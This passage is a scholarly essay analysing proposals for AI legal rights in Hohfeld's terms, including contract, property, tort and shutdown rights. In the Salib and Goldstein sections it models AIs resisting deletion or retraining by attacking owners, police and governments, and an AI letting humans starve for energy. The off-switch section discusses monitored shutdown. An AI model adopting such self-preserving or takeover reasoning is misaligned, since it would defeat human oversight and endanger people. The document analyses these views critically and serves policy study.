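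Kurki distinguishes holding rights from being a legal person. He treats legal personhood as a bundle of elements, each made up of Hohfeld's relations. The elements include protection of one's life, owning property, making contracts, bearing legal responsibility and not being someone else's property. An infant has mostly the passive elements, and a competent adult has the active ones too.

Suppose people come to believe that humanoid household robots feel pain, and the legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty to them. If the robots have ultimate value, they would then have claims, but Kurki doubts that they would be legal persons. Animals have similar claims today, as slaves once did, and the law has not classified either as persons. The robots would probably become legal persons if nobody could own them and the law treated an attempt to shut one down as attempted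 homicide. In *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, Kurki supports this distinction between holding rights and being a legal person with the example of foetuses, which have some rights on the interest theory although most lawyers do not regard them as persons.

Fasel objects in *Shaving Ockham* that a simpler theory explains these cases equally well. On that theory, a legal person is anything with *fundamental* legal rights, which other people's interests cannot easily override, such as a right to bodily liberty. But both theories seem to imply that the Robot Welfare Act's ban on gratuitous cruelty gives the robots a weak claim without making them persons.

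According to Kurki, an AI system without ultimate value can still hold claims if it administers a human project. He imagines a foundation that preserves an old manuscript and has a single AI system do all its work. The system has no interests of its own, but as administrator it has an interest in other people not interfering. It loses its claims if the foundation replaces it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that answers questions for a public library might have a claim that nobody block its answers, and would lose that claim if the library replaced it.

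Kurki's test for duties and powers is whether the AI system behaves in the right way. To make a contract, it doesn't have to understand contracts as a human does, as long as others can rely on it to adjust its behaviour after signing. He imagines a trading system that weighs the likely fines before engaging in insider trading. A legal duty could influence such a system, because the penalty makes breaking the law less profitable. Sampaio might reply that calculating a fine is different from obeying a norm. But some people pay their taxes only because they fear the penalty, and they still have a duty to pay. If Kurki is right, machines like this can have duties, so they no longer hold every privilege.

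Kurki accepts that an AI system with sole and irrevocable control of a company would be a legal person. But if the system stopped serving any human project, he thinks giving it a person's legal protections would probably be a moral error.

### Robots that work with people

Some claims may not need a legislature. In *Robot rights in joint action*, Löhr (2022) discusses what people owe each other when they do something together. If Arnold and Anita are hiking and Arnold walks off without telling her, she can demand an explanation. If they are playing chess, Arnold has no right to move his king two squares. Arnold and Anita enforce these rules themselves, without a court, by criticising each other, apologising or refusing to continue.

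Löhr then imagines Anita first as a human who behaves as before but has no conscious experience, and then as a robot that behaves the same way. In both cases, Arnold still learns from her criticism on what conditions she will keep working with him, and she still learns from his apology that he intends to meet them. Löhr argues that these functions of criticism and apology determine when words such as "entitled" apply, so such words apply to the robot too. He limits this claim to robots that can assess criticism, respond to it and refuse to cooperate, which he calls "cooperobs". In one example, a family member named John keeps pushing a household robot. The robot tells him to stop, remembers his face, and refuses to make him a sandwich until he apologises.

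In Hohfeld's terms, the robot has a claim that John not push it and a privilege to refuse to make the sandwich. Löhr denies that these really belong to the robot's owner. If the robot puts too much salt in the soup, Arnold can ask it for a reason or an apology, while the company that owns it could only have an engineer explain the algorithm.

This shows that the robot is the right one to complain to, but it doesn't show that anyone owes it anything. Löhr says only that his premise about the function of words is "not implausible". The sandwich rule could also be the owner's way of protecting an expensive machine. To test this, suppose the owner tells John that he may push the robot as much as he likes. If John then does nothing wrong by pushing it, the owner controlled the claim all along.

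Löhr gives the example of a customer service robot, much like a chatbot, that hangs up on a caller who insists on talking about politics. He thinks the caller owed it to the robot to stay on topic, but he says explicitly that none of this gives robots a right to speak freely.

### Emotions as a condition for rights

Löhr's account does not require a robot to have feelings, but Sunstein (2026) argues in *Does AI Have Rights?* that the capacity to experience emotions is both necessary and sufficient for rights. In his view, if an AI system has emotions, it has moral rights and should have legal rights too.

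In *Who Has Rights?*, Sunstein presents this as a friendly amendment to Bentham, who wrote that the question about animals was whether they can suffer. In Sunstein's version, a being that felt joy or boredom but could not suffer would still qualify for rights. An AI system would not gain rights by imitating emotions or by protecting itself, since an airplane can also protect itself. Sunstein thinks there is no fact of the matter and does not claim to prove his view, but he hopes readers will find it appealing.

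APA Blog's *AI Rights?* quotes a draft according to which an AI system with emotions should have a right against gratuitous cruelty and might have a right to life, without having a right to privacy, to own guns or to vote. The right against cruelty is a claim, and the system's emotions explain well why people would have a duty not to be cruel to it. They do not explain why it should have a power to sue or make contracts, since a dog has emotions but cannot use either power. Emotions may therefore be enough to justify some claims, but other incidents need a different justification.

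Emotions are also probably not necessary for legal rights, because companies have legal rights and no emotions. Sunstein allows for this, since he accepts that a legislature might give AI systems legal rights for instrumental reasons. He could therefore agree that Fredonia's chatbots have the rights in their constitution, but deny that they were entitled to them.

Su and Teo (2026), in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, offer an instrumental reason of this kind. They separate AI rights from sentience and moral personhood, and argue that such rights could counterbalance the concentration of corporate power over AI systems. They address the objection that legal duties alone could achieve the same goals. For example, a law could forbid a company to make its chatbot deceive users, and a regulator could enforce the ban without the company owing any duty to the chatbot. Giving the chatbot a claim as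 well would make a practical difference only if someone outside the company's control could enforce it.

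## Contracts, property and shutdown for AI agents

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the *Virginia Law Review*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that some future AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue in tort, which means seeking compensation for wrongs such as injury or property damage. The AI systems could then enforce their own claims, without a regulator or guardian. Salib and Goldstein aim to protect humans, so their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

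The argument concerns AI systems roughly as capable as people, which plan ahead and have some goals that humans do not want them to have. Humans can simply switch off weaker systems. Systems that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and so have no reason to bargain.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Under current law an AI system is its owner's property. If it pursues goals of its own, the owner has a reason to delete or retrain it, since the same computers could run a more useful system. The AI then has a reason to stop the owner and to disable the police and governments that would take the owner's side. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "AIs" and "humans". Each can ignore the other or attack by trying to disempower it permanently, which includes shutting an AI down.

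| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the humans. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each by ignoring each other. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the order of the payoffs makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

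Punishing AIs for bad behaviour would not help, because an AI that already expects humans to delete it has nothing more to lose. A right not to be shut down looks more promising. In Hohfeld's terms, it would be a claim against the owner, who could still make the AI work for human purposes all day. In one version of the model, an AI that obeys under these conditions gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. Neither side would gain by changing course, because the AI would get only 1,000 by attacking and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

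But this peace is fragile. Suppose a successful one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to ignoring it. Together they need more than 4,000, so no division of 3,999 gives both enough.

AIs might also doubt that humans would keep their word, because every protection for AIs requires humans to give something up. An AI would have a claim against its owner but no immunity against a legislature that could repeal the claim. Even a constitutional immunity would help only while humans respected the constitution.

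### How contracts could change the game

Salib and Goldstein think contracts are different because both sides gain from them. They imagine a buyer and a seller who each get 3 from a trade and 1 if neither performs. Without courts, someone who takes the other's goods or money and gives nothing back gets 5, and the victim gets 0. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade. If a court can make the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both prefer to keep the bargain.

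Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce an ordinary contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. One trade is worth only 3 to each side, far less than a successful attack, but the parties can repeat the trade many times. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it would gain from a successful attack.

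This sum treats a distant trade as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth 0.06 percent less than the one before, the total never passes 5,000, however long trading continues. The argument therefore works best if humans and AIs trade very often, which is possible, since Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements.

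They also go too far in calling cooperation the "dominant strategy" once AIs have contract rights. If humans attack, an AI still gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by trying to trade. Contracts make peace the best outcome for both sides, but each side has reason to keep the peace only if it expects the other to do so. Their later account of law as a way of coordinating such expectations seems to be a better description of what contract rights could do.

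Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do them, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost work. An AI that is short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, to free its chips for other work. An AI that is short of energy might not, since people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that this AI would do better to take the energy and let humans starve.

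### A $500 purchase

Suppose an AI agent buys $500 of computing time and the seller takes the money but does not deliver. Salib and Goldstein describe their package as rights of contract, property and tort. Translating those rights into Hohfeld's terms shows what the agent would need at each step.

| Step | The agent has | The seller has |
|---|---|---|
| The seller offers the computing time | Power to accept | Liability to become bound |
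| The agent accepts | Claim to the computing time, duty to pay $500 | Duty to deliver, claim to $500 |
| The agent pays | Power to transfer its money, used here to end its duty to pay | Ownership of the $500, and still the duty to deliver |
| The seller does not deliver | Claim to compensation, power to sue | Duty to compensate, liability to a lawsuit |

Today the business running the agent would normally hold all the positions in the middle column. If the agent tried to buy the computing time for itself, it could not make an enforceable contract, and the seller could keep the money without breaching any duty to the agent.

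The power to contract would be of little use by itself. If the seller refunded the $500, the agent's developer could take the money unless the agent had an immunity against losing it. Salib and Goldstein therefore add property rights. They also add tort rights, because someone who may freely destroy an AI can make threats instead of offers. These rights would give the agent a claim against each person that they not destroy it. They think suits for intentional harm are essential, but that AIs might manage without negligence suits if they are very good at taking precautions.

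The agent must also be able to owe the $500. Sampaio would deny that it can hold either this duty or the power to accept, because he thinks robots cannot act intentionally. Kurki's test, however, depends only on how the agent behaves. Salib and Goldstein see the agent's duties as one of the main benefits of the scheme, because an AI with money and plans has something to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud or violence.

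### The rights they leave out

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their workings private. Copies could soon outnumber humans and coordinate with each other. Rapid self-improvement could make humans expect to lose control, giving them a reason to attack first. Privacy would make it harder for humans to judge how powerful an AI was, and wars often start when each side misjudges the other's strength.

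In Hohfeld's terms, denying an AI a right can mean different things. If an AI merely lacks a claim to make copies of itself, nobody has to help it or let it do so, but it is still free to copy itself if it can. To make copying unlawful, the legislature has to remove the privilege, which means giving the AI a duty not to copy itself. To deny an AI privacy, it would be enough to withhold the claim and the immunity.

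The paper makes no strong prediction about political rights. A vote might help AIs protect their property from confiscatory taxes. But foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts without a vote, and governments rarely tax them so heavily that their contracts become worthless, because that would drive away useful trade.

### Switching off an AI that has rights

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, among others, oppose AI rights partly because they fear such rights would stop people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law would allow an off-switch even for an AI with fundamental rights.

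Alexander and Simon first distinguish companies from natural persons, such as human beings. In an earlier paper, *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) wrote that the law creates companies but merely recognises natural persons. According to Alexander and Simon, a state can therefore dissolve a company but cannot revoke a natural person's fundamental rights. In Hohfeld's terms, which they do not use, the company has a liability to dissolution and the natural person has an immunity against the revocation of those rights.

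Their conclusion that AIs with the legal status of companies raise no off-switch problem is too quick, because dissolving a company ends its legal relations but does not stop a computer program. After the dissolution, whoever controls the computers may have the privilege of switching the AI off, but somebody still has to be physically able to do it.

Alexander and Simon's main argument concerns AIs that might qualify as natural persons. Possible criteria include reasoning, autonomy, a lasting identity, consciousness, and a firm tendency to act morally and keep promises. Alexander and Simon don't think current language models qualify, and they don't recommend building systems that would. Such systems, if they existed, would plausibly have a right to continued existence, comparable to the human right to life.

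Switching the system off would not violate this right as long as somebody preserved its weights (the numbers that training produces) and its current state, because the system could resume later as the same individual. A shutdown would restrict its liberty, but states already restrict human liberty through quarantine, involuntary commitment and pretrial detention. A court balancing one person's rights against other people's safety looks for the least restrictive measure that will work. A reversible shutdown would usually be enough to protect people, so permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

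In Hohfeld's terms, the AI has a claim that nobody delete it and an immunity that ordinarily prevents others from cancelling that claim. It also has a claim to be left running, but the state has a power to suspend this second claim. An order suspending the claim gives the operator the privilege of switching the AI off.

Alexander and Simon want procedures to control this power. A trusted monitoring system that is not itself a person could switch off an AI that showed signs of being dangerous. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, and an agent the AI had chosen in advance would speak for it. The government would have to justify the shutdown again at regular intervals, because a permanent shutdown is equivalent to deletion. Some jurisdictions might still allow deletion after a trial for a very serious crime, but they think it should have to meet the same standards as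 the death penalty.

The argument understates how much an AI agent can lose by being switched off. Alexander and Simon write that a suspended system does not "surrender future opportunities". But an agent that has bought computing time for this week loses it if the review takes a month. A long shutdown could ruin its projects even if every file survived. These losses are a reason for quick reviews and perhaps for compensation after a mistake, though they do not make the shutdown unlawful.

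Their criteria also exclude many of the most dangerous systems. An AI that could not learn to behave morally would probably not qualify as a person, so it would have no right of its own against being switched off or deleted. The hard cases are AIs that qualified and later became dangerous, or that humans misjudged. The authors admit that locking up an AI because of a predicted risk may be the most controversial part of their plan.

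Legal protection might make an AI more willing to accept a shutdown, since it could expect to run again. Salib and Goldstein's doubt about whether humans would keep such promises applies here too. But storing a system is less of a burden on humans than letting it run and pursue its own goals, so they would have less reason to break a promise to store it. The AI company Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

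### Whether a few rights would lead to many

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, oppose giving AI the rights of either companies or natural persons. They argue that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious and, even if they were, would lack the kind of consciousness that personhood requires. They also argue that almost any rights for AI would start a slippery slope that ends with humans losing power.

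Hoel's *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026) explains why limited rights might lead to broader ones more readily for AIs than they did for companies. People find it easier to think of an AI as human, and AIs can argue for their own rights. They can also copy themselves, so they would soon outvote humans if they had the vote. Hoel thinks AI rights mean a loss of control because rights are for "freedom from control".

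Under Hohfeld's scheme, a legislature can grant an AI the power to buy computing time without the power to vote. Leibo and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), similarly treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can divide to solve particular problems. Some rights would also take very little control away from an AI's owner. If an AI had only a claim against gratuitous cruelty, its owner could still direct it, sell it and switch it off.

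Under Salib and Goldstein's package of rights, an AI agent could withhold its earnings from its developer and sue anyone who tried to destroy it, which would largely free it from the developer's control. A law on cruelty would take away much less control, so Hoel and Aguirre's objection is much stronger against the package.

The scheme also cannot show that the incidents would stay separate in politics. An agent with plenty of money but no vote could hire lobbyists to seek the right to vote. Hoel points out that companies have accumulated many of the rights of persons over several hundred years. Foreign companies are a counterexample, since they have contract rights without political rights, but humans own and run them. A constitution could reduce this risk by denying the legislature the power to give AIs the vote. Human voters would then have an immunity against that change, though a constitutional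 amendment could remove it.

### Duties without rights

Su and Teo consider the objection that duties on humans could replace rights for AI. Whether such duties could do so depends on what the right is for.

If the purpose is honest trade, duties are enough. The seller in the $500 example could owe the computing time to the business that runs the agent, and the business could sue. If the purpose is to prevent deletion, a law could require developers to store old models and let a regulator fine those that don't. This would achieve much of what Alexander and Simon want, although the regulator could decide not to act and nobody could complain on the AI's behalf.

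Salib and Goldstein's argument requires the AI itself to gain from trade, so that it has something to lose by attacking. Duties owed only to humans would not achieve this, because the agent is no better off if the business keeps both the computing time and any compensation. Anyone who rejects their model of the conflict, or thinks humans can avoid building such systems, has much less reason to give the agent rights of its own.

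### Bans on personhood and companies run by AI

Hoel and Aguirre report that at least four American states explicitly prohibit AI personhood. These bans probably change little for now. Alexander and colleagues found that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. But a ban stops courts from developing a different rule themselves. In Hohfeld's terms, it places courts under a disability, which the legislature can remove by repealing the ban.

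A ban on AI personhood need not rule out every Hohfeldian incident. If Kurki is right that animals have claims without being legal persons, a state could ban AI personhood and still forbid cruelty to AI systems. The ban would more clearly rule out an AI agent that made contracts, owned property and sued in its own name.

Delaware may be moving in another direction. According to Hoel and Aguirre, it is exploring a single-member entity, similar to a limited liability company, that an AI agent would run entirely. The table shows who would hold the main incidents under each arrangement, assuming that the Delaware entity has the usual rights of a company.

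| Incident | Ban on AI personhood | Company run by an AI | Salib and Goldstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to make contracts | The business using the AI | The company, through the AI | The AI |
| Claims and immunities over property | The business | The company | The AI |
| Power to sue | The business | The company, through the AI | The AI |
| Claim against destruction of the AI | The AI's owner | The AI's owner | The AI |
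| Power to vote in elections | No one on the AI's behalf | No one on the AI's behalf | No firm position |

Hoel writes that an AI running a company "inherits all those rights", including the right to spend money on elections. But the company would hold the rights, and the AI would only exercise them, as a chief executive does. A ban on AI personhood might not prevent AI-run companies, because the company would be the legal person.

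The distinction matters in practice only if somebody can remove the AI. If a human owner has the power to dismiss it, the AI has a liability to lose its position at any time, as a human manager does. If nobody has that power, the AI controls the company's money and lawsuits almost as if they were its own, subject mainly to the state's power to dissolve the company. Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems and that courts be able to read records of the systems' decisions. Delaware could follow the first recommendation by requiring every such company to have a human with the power to dismiss the AI.
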